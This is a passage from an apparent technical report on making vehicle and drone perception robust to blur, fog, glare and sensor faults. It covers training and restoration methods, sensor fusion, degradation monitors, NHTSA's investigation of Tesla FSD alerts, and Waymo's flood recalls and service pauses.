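For several blur strengths, the degraded mAP is the average over all of them. The clean-trained model averaged 0.325 over the eight strengths, so its score is 1 − (0.92 − 0.325) = 0.405. The 80% model reached 0.939. (The paper prints a second formula as if it were equivalent, but that one divides the 1 and the clean mAP by eight as well, which would give the clean-trained model 0.335. The published scores fit the first formula.)

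Like relative loss, the score measures only the drop in performance. A detector that never finds anything would get a perfect 1. Most of the models trained only on blurred images scored above 1 because they did worse on clean images than on blurred ones. Etzold and colleagues say that *r* does not show how good a model is, and they recommend reporting the mAP scores next to it.

The experiment covers one small detector and one artificial blur. Real motion blur can run in any direction, and it smears a passing car while leaving parked ones sharp. The strongest settings also go well beyond what a car camera normally produces by day. In the earlier example of a car crossing in front of the nuScenes camera, the smear was 10 pixels in an image 1,600 pixels wide, or 0.6%, slightly less than the weakest blur in this experiment. The strongest blur, 10.8%, would be a smear of 173 pixels in an image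 of that width. This comparison is rough, since objects in the experiment's photographs usually fill more of the frame than distant cars do in a street image. The large gain at 10.8% shows that the method works, but a car would probably gain less on an ordinary day because blur would reduce its detection accuracy less.

### Does the training carry over?

Training on blurred images helped the model even at blur strengths it had not seen before. Etzold and colleagues did not test whether it also helps in fog or at night. It may not, because training on noise made networks perform worse in fog in the earlier experiments on image patterns.

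Much more varied training seems to carry over better to unfamiliar corruptions. In *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on computer-generated pictures and redrew some of the training pictures in the visual style of others. The redrawing made the generated pictures worse by the usual measure of image quality, but they were surprisingly good training material. The best classifier correctly identified 93.5% of the corrupted pictures in a ten-class test and 50.9% in a harder one. The test corruptions did not include redrawing in another style, so the training must have taught the classifiers something more general. However, these were tiny pictures of single objects, and street scenes are harder.

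A developer can also target particular weather by training a second model to turn clear images into snowy or rainy ones. *From Snow to Rain* (2026), which compares such methods on traffic signs, argues that they produce more realistic training data than fixed image filters do.

Much of the gain measured on artificial degradation disappears on real degradation. In *Delving into Cascaded Instability*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared several versions of the detector YOLOv8 in haze. A version with built-in image filters, trained on artificial haze, scored 81.0 out of 100 on new images with artificial haze, compared with 54.3 for the plain detector. On 4,322 photographs of real haze, it scored 50.3 against 45.3, so its advantage fell from about 27 points to 5. The real photographs also contain different scenes, so the haze itself may not account for all of the difference.

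Results from simulators should be read with caution. In *Impact Analysis of Data Drift Towards The Development of Safety-Critical Automotive System*, Hossain, Ahammed and colleagues (2024) added simulated images of tilted traffic signs, and of signs in fog, rain and poor light, to a detector's training data. The detector's precision rose from 58.3% to 97.5%. But the test had only four images of each of eight signs, all from the same simulator, and the improved model had trained on more than twice as many images as the original.

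### Restoring the image first

A developer can leave the detector unchanged and put a second network in front of it that estimates the clean image from a degraded one. This restoration network learns from pairs of clean and artificially degraded images. The approach is attractive to a company that bought its detector and cannot retrain it.

Zhao and colleagues tested this too. The table shows YOLOv8's mAP (out of 100, at an overlap threshold of 0.5) without and with a restoration network.

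| Condition | Restoration network | Artificial degradation | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haze | ConvIR | 54.3 → 80.5 | 45.3 → 49.3 |
| Low light | LLFormer | 63.4 → 66.2 | 50.0 → 46.6 |
| Low light | Retinexformer | 63.4 → 67.8 | 50.0 → 47.6 |

In real low light, both restoration networks made the detector perform worse. With another detector, RT-DETR, ConvIR added almost 25 points on artificial haze but nothing on real haze.

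Zhao and colleagues attribute the problem to the two networks' sensitivity to small changes. They measure it with the *Lipschitz constant*, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. Their estimates for individual images were between 1 and 3.5 for the restoration network and nearly ten times as high for the detector. When the networks are chained, these factors can multiply. If the restoration network doubles a small disturbance and the detector magnifies it fifteenfold, the output may change thirty times as much as the input did. An error in the restored image too small for a person to notice can then move or remove one of the detector's boxes.

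This probably explains some of the instability, but it doesn't explain why restoration helps with artificially darkened images and hurts with real night images. A simpler reason may be that the artificial images were ordinary photographs with the brightness turned down. Real night photographs are also noisy, and a network that has learned only to brighten images will brighten the noise as well.

Training the detector on degraded images often works at least as well as restoring the images first. In the same study, YOLOv8 trained on artificial haze reached 49.3 on real haze, the same score as with ConvIR, without needing a second network. Trained on artificially darkened images, it reached 51.6 in real low light, better than with either restoration network.

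Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026) compared the two remedies more systematically in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*. They trained detectors to spot small drones in the sky, added artificial fog at five densities, and then removed it with the restoration network DehazeFormer. Fog mostly made the detectors miss drones and caused few false alarms. Restoration clearly helped detectors trained only on clear images, but it made little difference to those trained on fog and sometimes made them worse.

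The next table shows how well a tracker followed a drone through one video in the densest fog. The score is 1 minus the ratio of errors (misses, false alarms and identity mix-ups) to true positions.

| Detector | Training images | Foggy video | Restored video |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11n | All clear | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| YOLO11n | Half foggy | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| YOLO11n | All foggy | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| YOLO11s | All clear | 0.00 | 0.64 |
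| YOLO11s | Half foggy | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| YOLO11s | All foggy | 0.77 | 0.76 |

One video is too little evidence to explain why restoration lowered the score of the fifth detector in the table from 0.58 to 0.11 but helped the second. Because restoration can do this much harm, it needs testing with the exact detector that will use it.

The restored images were also less accurate than they looked. On another set of drone images with the densest fog, DehazeFormer's typical error was about 16 brightness steps out of 255, judging by the quality score that Pouladi and colleagues report. That is almost as large as the 18-step difference between the pedestrian's coat and the wall behind her in the earlier example, where she stood 50 metres away in fog.

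Other researchers disagree about whether restoring images before detection helps. *Salient Object Detection in Complex Weather Conditions via Noise Indicators* (2025) concludes from earlier work that restoring first generally does worse than training on bad weather, and *FR-DETR* (2026) criticises restoration networks for adding computation with little gain in accuracy. But *Unifying Physically-Informed Weather Priors in A Single Model for Image Restoration* (2026) reports that its own restoration method improves detection in both artificial and real bad weather. These findings can both be true, because restoration is a reasonable choice for a detector that has never trained on bad weather and cannot be retrained, but a poor substitute for training otherwise.

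Repair time varies widely. Zhao and colleagues list networks that need between about 16 billion and 775 billion arithmetic operations. A chip that sustained 20 trillion operations per second would take less than 1 millisecond to run the smallest network and about 39 milliseconds to run the largest, before the detector could start.

### Updating the model on the road

*Test-time adaptation* changes the model while it is in use, based on unlabelled incoming data. The simplest form replaces outdated normalisation statistics, as described earlier. More extensive methods also adjust some of the model's weights.

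Without labels, such a method needs another sign that an adjustment is an improvement. A common choice is confidence. If a model gives a pedestrian a probability *q*, its uncertainty, or entropy, is

H = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

*H* is largest at q = 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. The method adjusts the weights slightly to make *H* smaller. That tends to push a probability of 0.6 up towards 1 and one of 0.4 down towards 0, whether or not a pedestrian is there. When an image is only slightly unfamiliar, most of the model's guesses are still right, so the adjustments mostly help. In dense fog, they may cause the model to miss a faint pedestrian.

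*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adds a second signal for models that plan a car's path. At each step, the method compares the position the model had predicted for that moment with the car's actual position, and discards any adjustment that would have made the earlier prediction worse. It changes only about 0.11% of the model's weights and takes 19.9 milliseconds on average, during which a car at 50 km/h moves 28 centimetres.

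It recovered 36.4% of the lost accuracy in the planned path and removed 30.0% of the added collisions, averaged over several models under severe corruption. On NAVSIM, the driving test described in the previous section, it recovered only 9.3% of the lost score. If fog had lowered a score from 90 to 80, a recovery of that size would raise the score to about 81.

The comparison with the car's actual position may also work less well in a real automated car. These tests used recordings of people driving properly, so the actual position was a reliable reference. An automated car goes where its model steers it. If fog makes the model plan a path into the wrong lane and the car follows it, the predicted and actual positions match, so the method detects no error to correct.

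The model can also drift, because each adjustment builds on the one before and small mistakes can add up over a long drive. A model that has adapted to a dark tunnel still has to work when the car comes out into the sun. Fang and colleagues keep the weights close to a running average of their recent values, but that average can also drift away from the original model. They reset the model at the end of each short recording, so they didn't test what happens after an hour of continuous adaptation.

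Deadlines change which method is best. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) tested nine adaptation methods on corrupted photographs under various time limits. In one kind of test, images arrive in batches at a fixed rate, and the system loses any batch it has no time to process. Its useful accuracy is the share of batches it processes multiplied by its accuracy on them. A standard network without adaptation was right for 18% of heavily corrupted images. An adaptation method so slow that it misses half of the batches would have to be right for more than 36% of the rest to do better.

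The method that most often won without a time limit lost in 211 of the 240 timed tests. Sreeram and colleagues also cite a method that first generates a cleaner version of the input and takes 810 times as long as the plain model. That is far too slow for a car and not much better for a drone survey. At that ratio, the 18 minutes that the damage model needed for the buildings from the 2024 hurricanes would become about ten days. Unlike a car, a disaster team has time to ask a person for a few labels, as Microsoft's HASTE platform does.

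Most of this research concerns classifiers, which produce a single output. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) calls test-time adaptation "barely explored in detection", where the method may also have to correct the bounding boxes.

Processing times measured in a laboratory also may not hold in a car. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested five driving models on a vehicle's own computer against a deadline of 1.2 seconds. Three of the five missed it when the vehicle's usual display and camera software was also running. One of them, WAM-Flow, missed the deadline by only 7 milliseconds when only the model's computation was timed, but took almost 2.7 seconds under full load. Adaptation that adds 20 milliseconds in a laboratory may therefore add considerably more in a car.

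### How much weight should a bad sensor get?

A second sensor can supply information that the first one lost, which no training or restoration can do. But the car's software then has to determine how much weight to give each sensor's data.

Suppose a camera puts a car 50 metres ahead, with a typical error of 5 metres, and a lidar normally has a typical error of 0.5 metres. A standard way to combine two such measurements is to weight each by 1 divided by the square of its error:

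distance = (c/σc² + l/σl²) / (1/σc² + 1/σl²)

Here *c* and *l* are the two measured distances and σc and σl their errors. The lidar gets a hundred times the camera's weight, which is sensible in clear air. In fog, it may detect droplets 10 metres away instead of the car ahead. If the software still assumes a lidar error of 0.5 metres, the combined distance is 10.4 metres, and the automated car may brake hard unnecessarily. The camera alone would have given 50 metres, and raising the lidar's assumed error to 50 metres would have given 49.6.

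The lidar did harm only because the software kept relying on it. Learned fusion is more complicated than this formula, but it can fail in the same way. MoME, the detector that lidar crosstalk almost disabled, was designed to cope with failed sensors. It scored an mAP of 42.4 with no lidar data, against 10.8 with crosstalk. Corrupted lidar data was therefore much worse than none, as the late camera images were for detecting pedestrians in Zoox's recording. MoME's safeguards presumably responded to missing lidar data but not to wrong data that looked plausible. Crosstalk barely affected other detectors, so the problem is not inherent in using two sensors.

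Tao and colleagues trained a driving model to estimate how unreliable each part of each sensor's data is. During training, their software damages the data in 13 ways, such as mud on the lens or a blocked wedge of the lidar scan, and records exactly where. The model learns to raise its uncertainty estimate *V* in those places, up to about 20 times the clean value for many of its outputs. The weight of each part is then

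weight = exp(−ηV)

where the model learns the factor η. With η at 0.1, for example, raising *V* from 1 to 20 would lower the weight from 0.90 to 0.14. A patch of mud thus loses most of its influence while the rest of the image keeps its own. A second factor shifts trust between the camera and the lidar as a whole, but never takes all of it away from either.

They compared this method with others in a simulator. The table shows the driving scores out of 100.

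| Method | Camera corrupted | Lidar corrupted | Both corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corrupted sensor alone | 18.4 | 16.8 | – |
| Both sensors, equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| Weighted by estimated reliability | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

Adding an uncorrupted lidar to a corrupted camera more than doubled the score when the sensors were weighted by reliability. With equal weights, the score fell slightly, though by less than the usual variation between runs.

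The test faults came from the same 13 types as the training faults, so the model might not detect new kinds of fault. Even among those 13 types, a colour shift barely raised the model's uncertainty. When both sensors were bad, the model gave more weight to the camera, which it estimated to be the better of the two, although the camera was also getting worse. The whole model takes 34 milliseconds per image.

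Reliability weights also help when detectors are already trained on degraded data. *Bridging Multimodal Fusion and Expert Routing via Spectral Reliability Descriptors* (2026) added random blur and noise to the training data, then tested detectors on drone images of vehicles taken with ordinary and infrared cameras. An ordinary detector kept an average of 92.0% of its score on clean images under six kinds of degradation. A detector that estimates the reliability of its inputs kept 97.1% and also scored slightly higher on clean images.

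### Repair before fusion

Thai and colleagues repair the data after each sensor's own network has processed it and before the detector combines the results. They leave the existing detector unchanged and insert small networks that correct its internal values. These corrections start at zero, so the detector initially behaves as before. The added networks then train on artificially corrupted data to make corrections that improve detection, not to reproduce a clean image. They stay fixed once the car is in use.

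On Focals Conv-F, an older detector, this repair raised the average precision over 20 corruptions from 73.7 to 77.0 and barely changed the score on clean data. In artificial snow, the score rose from 34.6 to 54.7. The repair added 3.5 milliseconds to the detector's 43.5-millisecond runtime. That is worthwhile for a detector already in use, but RoboFusion-L reaches 85.3 in the same snow, so replacing the older detector would help far more.

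MoME gained much less. Repair raised its average over the corruptions from 62.2 to 63.2, and only 11 of the 21 corruptions improved. It also added 5.8 milliseconds and lowered clean performance by half a point. Repair works when useful information is left in the data. With crosstalk, it raised the score from 10.8 to 16.3, but switching the lidar off would have given about 42.

### Stored images of the street

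A car can also use older images of the same street in better conditions. *PriorEye* (Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini, 2026) gives a driving model compressed versions of Google Street View pictures from the next 100 metres of its route, about one every 5 metres. If snow covers the camera, a stop sign may still be visible in the stored picture.

They pasted transparent pictures of real dirt over the camera images and measured the score on a hard version of NAVSIM.

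| Camera images | Without stored images | With stored images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| Fingerprints | 40.0 | 45.1 |
| Frost | 34.6 | 38.1 |
| Light mud | 42.3 | 47.9 |
| Heavy mud | 21.0 | 32.8 |

Averaged over five kinds of dirt, the loss shrank from 20.6% to 13.9% of the score with clean cameras. The stored images added almost 12 points in heavy mud, but in frost they added no more than they did with clean cameras, and it isn't obvious why.

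Stored images can be out of date or belong to the wrong place. When Yeon and colleagues swapped them for images from 500 metres away, the score with clean cameras fell from 48.6 to 45.3, still slightly above the score of the model without stored images. The score didn't fall further because the model can use a fixed set of learned values when the stored images don't fit. Without that fallback, it fell to 38.5.

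The method adds 9.3 milliseconds. Its stored data take up 939 megabytes for 6.5 square kilometres. At that rate, a city of 1,000 square kilometres would need about 144 gigabytes. The method's main limit is that a stored picture can show a crossing but not the person on it today.

### Cameras alone, or several kinds of sensor?

Tesla and Waymo disagree about whether extra sensors are worth having. Tesla relies on cameras, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued in a post on X in August 2025 that lidar and radar make a car less safe, because the software has no way to determine which sensor to follow when they conflict with the cameras. He wrote that Tesla had switched off the radars in its cars to make them safer. At a company event in 2019, he had also dismissed lidar as expensive and unnecessary. Waymo's sixth-generation system, presented in 2024, combines 13 cameras with four lidars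 and six radars. The company argued that overlapping sensors of different kinds give the car a reliable view by day and night and in a range of weather.

Musk's point about disagreement is a serious one. Crosstalk made MoME worse than it was with no lidar, and fusion with equal weights wasted a good lidar completely. But these are failures of particular fusion methods, and reliability weights made the same lidar very valuable. Removing the second sensor ends the disagreement without making the camera right. If the sun has turned part of the image pure white, a car with only cameras has no conflicting measurement to confuse it, and possibly no measurement of the pedestrian either. (Musk also offered as evidence that Waymo's cars could not drive on highways. They began taking members of the public on freeways that November.)

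The cost argument against lidar is stronger. Cheaper cars sell in larger numbers, so they can collect more recordings of rare situations for training. Those recordings may prevent more crashes in clear weather than a lidar would prevent in bad weather, but neither company has published figures that settle the question.

The case for using several kinds of sensor depends on their failing at different times. Suppose a camera misses one pedestrian in 100 and a second sensor misses one in 50. If the misses are unrelated, both sensors miss the same pedestrian only once in 5,000. If half of the camera's misses happen in fog that makes the second sensor miss too, both miss one in 200. Fog hardly affects radar, so radar may be a better partner for a camera in fog than lidar is. At night lidar may well be the better partner, because it provides its own light and has much finer resolution than radar.

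The existing evidence favours extra sensors but isn't conclusive. The U.S. Department of Transportation's track tests, in which bad weather affected the camera-only system most consistently, used ordinary driver assistance systems from 2022 or earlier. The nine poor-visibility incidents that NHTSA is examining raise concerns about one camera-only system but don't show whether lidar or radar would have prevented the crashes. MoME's score fell from 71.2 to 42.4 without lidar, but that isn't a fair measure of camera-only detection, because a detector built for cameras alone would have learned to make better use of them.

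A fairer test would use recordings from a fleet that carries all the sensors. Researchers would train two systems on the same recordings, one using every sensor and one using only cameras, with equal computing power and development effort. They would then run both on new recordings from fog, low sun, rain and darkness, and count how often each misses somebody in the car's path and how often it would brake unnecessarily. If Musk is right, conflicts between sensors should cause more errors than the extra sensors prevent. A second comparison, at equal cost, could test the argument about price by giving the camera-only system more training data. Waymo has the recordings for such a test, but Tesla would have to fit more sensors to some of its cars.

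Crash statistics would be even more convincing, but they accumulate slowly. Suppose one system had two injury crashes per million kilometres in fog and the other had one. Each would have to drive about 12 million kilometres in fog before the difference clearly exceeded chance. If fog made up 1% of their driving, each would have to drive 1.2 billion kilometres in total. The two fleets would also have to drive on similar roads at similar speeds, and either both or neither would need a person at the wheel.

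## Can a system notice that its data is too poor in time to act?

Even with training, repair and extra sensors, a model's output is still unreliable in some conditions. A system can still avoid harm in those conditions if it detects them and does something safer, such as slowing down or withholding a damage label. *Degradation detection* means judging whether the current input is too poor to rely on. Because the correct output is not known at inference time, detection has to use indirect signs.

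### Checks on the signal

Software can check the raw data for missing or repeated frames, or count the pure white pixels, without any information about the street. Checking sharpness takes slightly more arithmetic. For each pixel in a row, the software adds the brightness of its two neighbours and subtracts twice its own. Across a sharp edge with the values 40, 40, 120, 120, the results for the two middle pixels are 80 and −80. If blur spreads the edge out to 40, 40, 60, 80, 100, 120, 120, the only nonzero results are 20 and −20. The sum of the squared results falls from 12,800 to 800, so a low sum over the whole image suggests blur.

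This check adds almost no delay, but it can't distinguish a blurred image from a sharp image of something plain, such as a concrete wall. Noise makes neighbouring pixels differ, so the check can also mistake a noisy image for a sharp one.

More elaborate checks have similar gaps. The camera-health model that Aher tested reacted to underexposure but hardly to poor focus. Checks can also be slow: the production car took about 15 minutes to report that its radar was covered in epoxy.

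### Comparing sensors

Two sensors that measure the same object should agree to within their usual errors. Suppose a camera puts a car at distance *c*, with a typical error of σc, and a lidar puts it at *l*, with a typical error of σl. Software can then calculate

r = |c − l| / √(σc² + σl²)

and raise an alarm if *r* exceeds 3, for example. With errors of 5 metres for the camera and 0.5 metres for the lidar, distances of 50 and 48 metres give an *r* of 0.4, which is normal. If the lidar picks up fog droplets 10 metres away instead of the car, *r* rises to 8.

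The comparison reveals a fault but not which sensor has it. A third sensor can settle that, provided that it fails for different reasons. (A car with cameras alone, the design Tesla prefers, can compare overlapping cameras, which works better for mud on one lens than for glare or fog that affects several at once.)

A monitor could also flag a mismatch between the number of lidar points and what a camera detects. When Stowe and colleagues put a heavily sandblasted plate in front of a lidar, the lidar lost about 97% of its points from a nearby car, while a camera behind sandblasted plates still detected the car from its usual distance. They did not test such a monitor.

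Comparing sensors fails when both miss the same thing. If fog hides a pedestrian from both the camera and the lidar, both record an empty road and the comparison shows no disagreement. Slow drift in a sensor's alignment is also hard to catch, because the disagreement grows only a little each week and no single comparison stands out.

### Distance from the development data

A monitor can measure how unusual an input is compared with the data used to develop the model. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, *z*. From the training images, the developer calculates the average list, μ, and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each number varies and which of them vary together. The *Mahalanobis distance* of a new image is

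D = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

For a single number, this is the distance from the average in standard deviations. If the training images have an average brightness of 110 with a standard deviation of 20, a night image with a brightness of 30 has a distance of 4.

Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used a refined version of this distance. They trained a network on ten classes of animals and vehicles, then tested whether the monitor could detect photographs of house numbers. With the limit set to let 95% of the familiar pictures pass, it caught 96% of the house numbers, while a check based on the network's own confidence caught only 32%. However, they had tuned the monitor on some of the house numbers, and it did worse without that tuning. The house numbers were also unfamiliar images rather than degraded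 ones, so the result is only a rough guide to how well the method would detect mud or fog.

Distance measures how unfamiliar an image is, not how likely the model is to fail. Mud covering 2% of the image may barely change *z*, even if it hides a child. A clean image of an unfamiliar town may be far from the training data even though the model handles it well.

In disaster response, a much simpler measure of distance from the development data is sometimes enough. The Dekle Beach image was about twice as coarse as any image in that data, so comparing resolutions would have flagged it before the model ran. The same check would have missed a sharp image whose stored building outlines did not line up with the houses.

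### The model's own uncertainty

The model's output also contains clues, such as a low probability for its best answer. Disagreement between several separately trained models is another clue, though running five models takes about five times the computing. Checking the output directly is useful because it may be fine even when the image is poor.

A system that fails to detect poor data typically makes confident errors, as did the small vision-language model that Ferdous tested in severe low light. Training a model on known faults helps, but the driving model by Tao and colleagues still hardly reacted to a colour shift, one of the faults it was trained on.

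Combining the approaches makes sense because each misses different things. But if any one of four monitors can raise the alarm, their false alarms also add up.

### More false alarms than real ones

Someone has to choose the limit at which a monitor raises an alarm. A stricter limit catches more bad data but also flags more good data. Because bad data is fairly rare, most alarms can be false even if the monitor is accurate. The table compares two limits for the same monitor over 10,000 minutes of driving, assuming the data is dangerously poor during 100 of them.

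| | Strict limit | Loose limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bad minutes caught | 95 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Good minutes flagged | 198 of 9,900 (2%) | 20 of 9,900 (0.2%) |
| Share of alarms that are real | 32% | 80% |
| Bad minutes without an alarm | 5 | 20 |

Frequent checks make this harder. A monitor that checks ten frames a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so even one false alarm per 100,000 checks adds up to about one every three hours. Software can filter out isolated errors by waiting for five bad frames in a row before it reacts, but this takes 0.4 seconds, during which a vehicle moving at 30 metres per second travels 12 metres. Waiting also doesn't help with the concrete wall, which looks blurred in every frame.

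The best limit for raising an alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. If the car only eases off the accelerator, a false alarm delays it by a few seconds, so a strict limit is fine. Hard braking on a motorway for no reason can cause a rear-end collision. A driver who gets many false warnings will probably start to ignore warnings, which makes the real ones less useful. In a damage survey, a false alarm wastes an inspector's time or leaves a house without a label.

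### When the warning arrives with the obstacle

A car that travels at speed *v*, takes a time *t* to react and then brakes at a rate *a* needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with 1.5 seconds to react and braking at 6 metres per second squared, that is 45 + 75 = 120 metres. (The stopping distances in earlier sections assumed immediate braking.) Solving for *v* gives the highest speed at which the car can stop within the distance it can see.

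| Distance the car can see | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 120 m | 30 m/s (108 km/h) |
| 100 m | 27 m/s (96 km/h) |
| 80 m | 23 m/s (84 km/h) |
| 50 m | 17 m/s (62 km/h) |
| 30 m | 12 m/s (43 km/h) |

Suppose fog has cut visibility to 80 metres, the car is still doing 30 metres per second, and a stationary lorry appears. The system immediately alerts the driver, who starts braking 45 metres later, with 35 metres left, and hits the lorry at about 79 km/h. The alert was correct but too late, because the car had been going too fast since visibility dropped.

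The alarm therefore has to respond to the loss of view, not the obstacle. Slowing gently from 30 to 23 metres per second, at 2 metres per second squared, takes about 3.4 seconds. With the driver's reaction time, the warning has to come about 5 seconds, or 135 metres, before the view shrinks to 80 metres. Such a warning is realistic in fog that thickens gradually. If the view shrinks from 120 to 80 metres over ten seconds, the car can match its speed to the view by slowing at about 0.7 metres per second squared.

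A car's cameras give no advance warning of glare when the car comes over a hill into low sun. But the sun's position is predictable, so software with a map and a clock could slow the car before it reaches the top.

Automatic braking shortens the reaction time. Braking from 30 metres per second takes 75 metres, so a car whose computer reacted within 0.17 seconds could still stop within 80 metres, but only if the detector recognised the lorry as soon as it came into view. In fog, the detector may need several frames, or may recognise the lorry only at 60 metres. A monitor that estimates the distance at which the detector can recognise objects is more useful than one that only classifies the camera as good or bad, because the car can adjust its speed to that distance.

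### The investigation of Tesla's warnings

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, is examining whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) warns drivers too late in poor visibility. FSD relies on a supervising driver, so its warnings must leave the driver enough time to react.

NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October 2024, after receiving four reports of crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One was the fatal crash in Arizona in November 2023, and another caused an injury. This first stage, a preliminary evaluation, covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

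Tesla's degradation detection dates from mid-2021, when the company began to switch from cameras and radar to cameras alone. According to NHTSA, Tesla started work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, seven months after the Arizona crash and one day after filing its report on the crash. NHTSA does not say that the update was connected to the crash, though the dates suggest it.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. By then it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. In 2024 the agency was looking at how FSD's controls react to poor visibility in general. It now alleges, more narrowly, that the degradation detection fails to recognise a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately.

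In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, alerts were missing or came only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports six of these possible additional cases.

According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That doesn't mean it would have prevented them, and Tesla does not claim any effect on the other six. The company also announced in April 2025 that a method called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. Using rawer sensor data could plausibly preserve detail that normal image processing discards, but it can't recover detail from pixels that the sun has already saturated.

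On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asks for the same kind of times that decide the outcome in the stopping example. For each condition, such as fog or glare, Tesla must state how long the system takes to recognise it after it comes into view, how soon an alert follows, and how long after the alert FSD switches off. Tesla must also list any conditions the system can't recognise. For each crash, it must give the time between the last visibility alert and the impact, and the speed at impact.

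NHTSA also asks what studies or tests supported Tesla's decision in 2024 to change its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove the chime. It asks what Tesla did to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they cause, and whether the system then missed more real cases. A quieter alert may be sensible if most of the earlier alerts were false. The agency has requested counts of true and false alarms, which should help to establish whether they were.

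Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. On 5 August, the company asked for six more weeks to answer eight of the requests, including those on the individual crashes and on false alarms. NHTSA agreed the next day and moved the deadline for those eight to 23 September, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). Tesla's answer on the system's general detection and alert times was still due in August.

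This memo appears to be the newest public document in the case, and Tesla's figures do not appear to be public. As far as the public record shows in early December 2026, the investigation is still open and NHTSA has not established a defect. Electrek reports that the agency typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would mean by September 2027 in this case, and then either closes the case or pushes for a recall.

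The nine crashes are good evidence that late or missing alerts occur, but they can't show how often. NHTSA looked at these drives because they ended in a crash, so the sample leaves out drives on which an alert came in time. The agency has asked for FSD's monthly mileage but not for a breakdown by weather, so even a complete answer may not yield a crash rate for fog. The count may also be too low, because gaps in Tesla's data and labels kept the company from identifying relevant crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes some may have gone unreported.

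### Handing over, slowing and stopping

A correct alarm prevents harm only if the system has a safer option. The main fallbacks differ greatly in how much time they need.

| Fallback | Time needed | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over to a driver | Several seconds | Somebody has to stay alert | The driver is distracted or also dazzled |
| Slow down | A few seconds | Delay, and faster traffic behind | The view shortens faster than the car slows |
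| Stop | Seconds, plus time to find a safe place | A blocked road | Another vehicle hits the stationary car |
| Suspend the service | Hours | All trips, including safe ones | The weather worsens sooner than expected |
| Withhold an output | Almost none | No information about that place | Somebody takes a blank for "no damage" |

A distracted driver needs much longer than 1.5 seconds. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, the driver normally has at least 10 seconds to take over before the car begins to stop by itself. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 300 metres in that time, and it has to keep driving safely using the same data that triggered the alarm.

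FSD gives no such grace period, because its driver is supposed to be watching all the time. Tesla's own publicity may weaken that assumption, since a driver who believes FSD works in all conditions has little reason to pay more attention in fog. NHTSA asked the company whether certain public statements match what the system can do, including Tesla's post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's that it "can operate in all conditions".

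Slowing down is usually the best first response to a partial loss of data. It needs no driver, is easy to reverse, and brings the vehicle's speed back in line with how far it can see. Stopping is safer for the people ahead but creates a new obstacle for those behind. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that Teslas with driver assistance engaged were stationary in live lanes in both crashes. Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports, so it is unknown whether poor sensor data contributed to the stops.

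Fallbacks that rely on people can also break down when many vehicles need them at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a power cut in December 2025 that disabled traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis could cross junctions without working lights by themselves, but they sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote staff. So many requests arrived at once that some answers came late, which added to the traffic jams. Fog over a whole city could cause a similar rush of requests, although the cars' sensors were not the problem in this case.

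A system may also detect a problem but respond too weakly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that slowed but still drove into an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026. According to the recall documents quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects such water on faster roads.

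Deep water required a stop, though slowing would have been a reasonable response to fog. Waymo recalled up to 3,791 vehicles and updated their software. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* reports that less than two weeks after the update, another empty car got stuck in floodwater in Atlanta, and the company paused its service in five cities.

### Suspending a service

An operator can also take all its vehicles off the road in response to a weather forecast, which doesn't require any car to detect a problem within seconds.

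On 18 November 2026, Waymo suspended its service in the San Francisco Bay Area during a storm because of heavy rain and local flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars had caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets.

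The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in a register of robot incidents, reports that the pause began around 11 a.m. One car was blocking a flooded junction, and another was disabled elsewhere in the city. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand.

None of these reports attributes the stalled cars to degraded sensor data. The water may have been too deep to cross, in which case a car with perfect data would also have had to stop. The case is still an example of the fallback, which came after cars had already got stuck.

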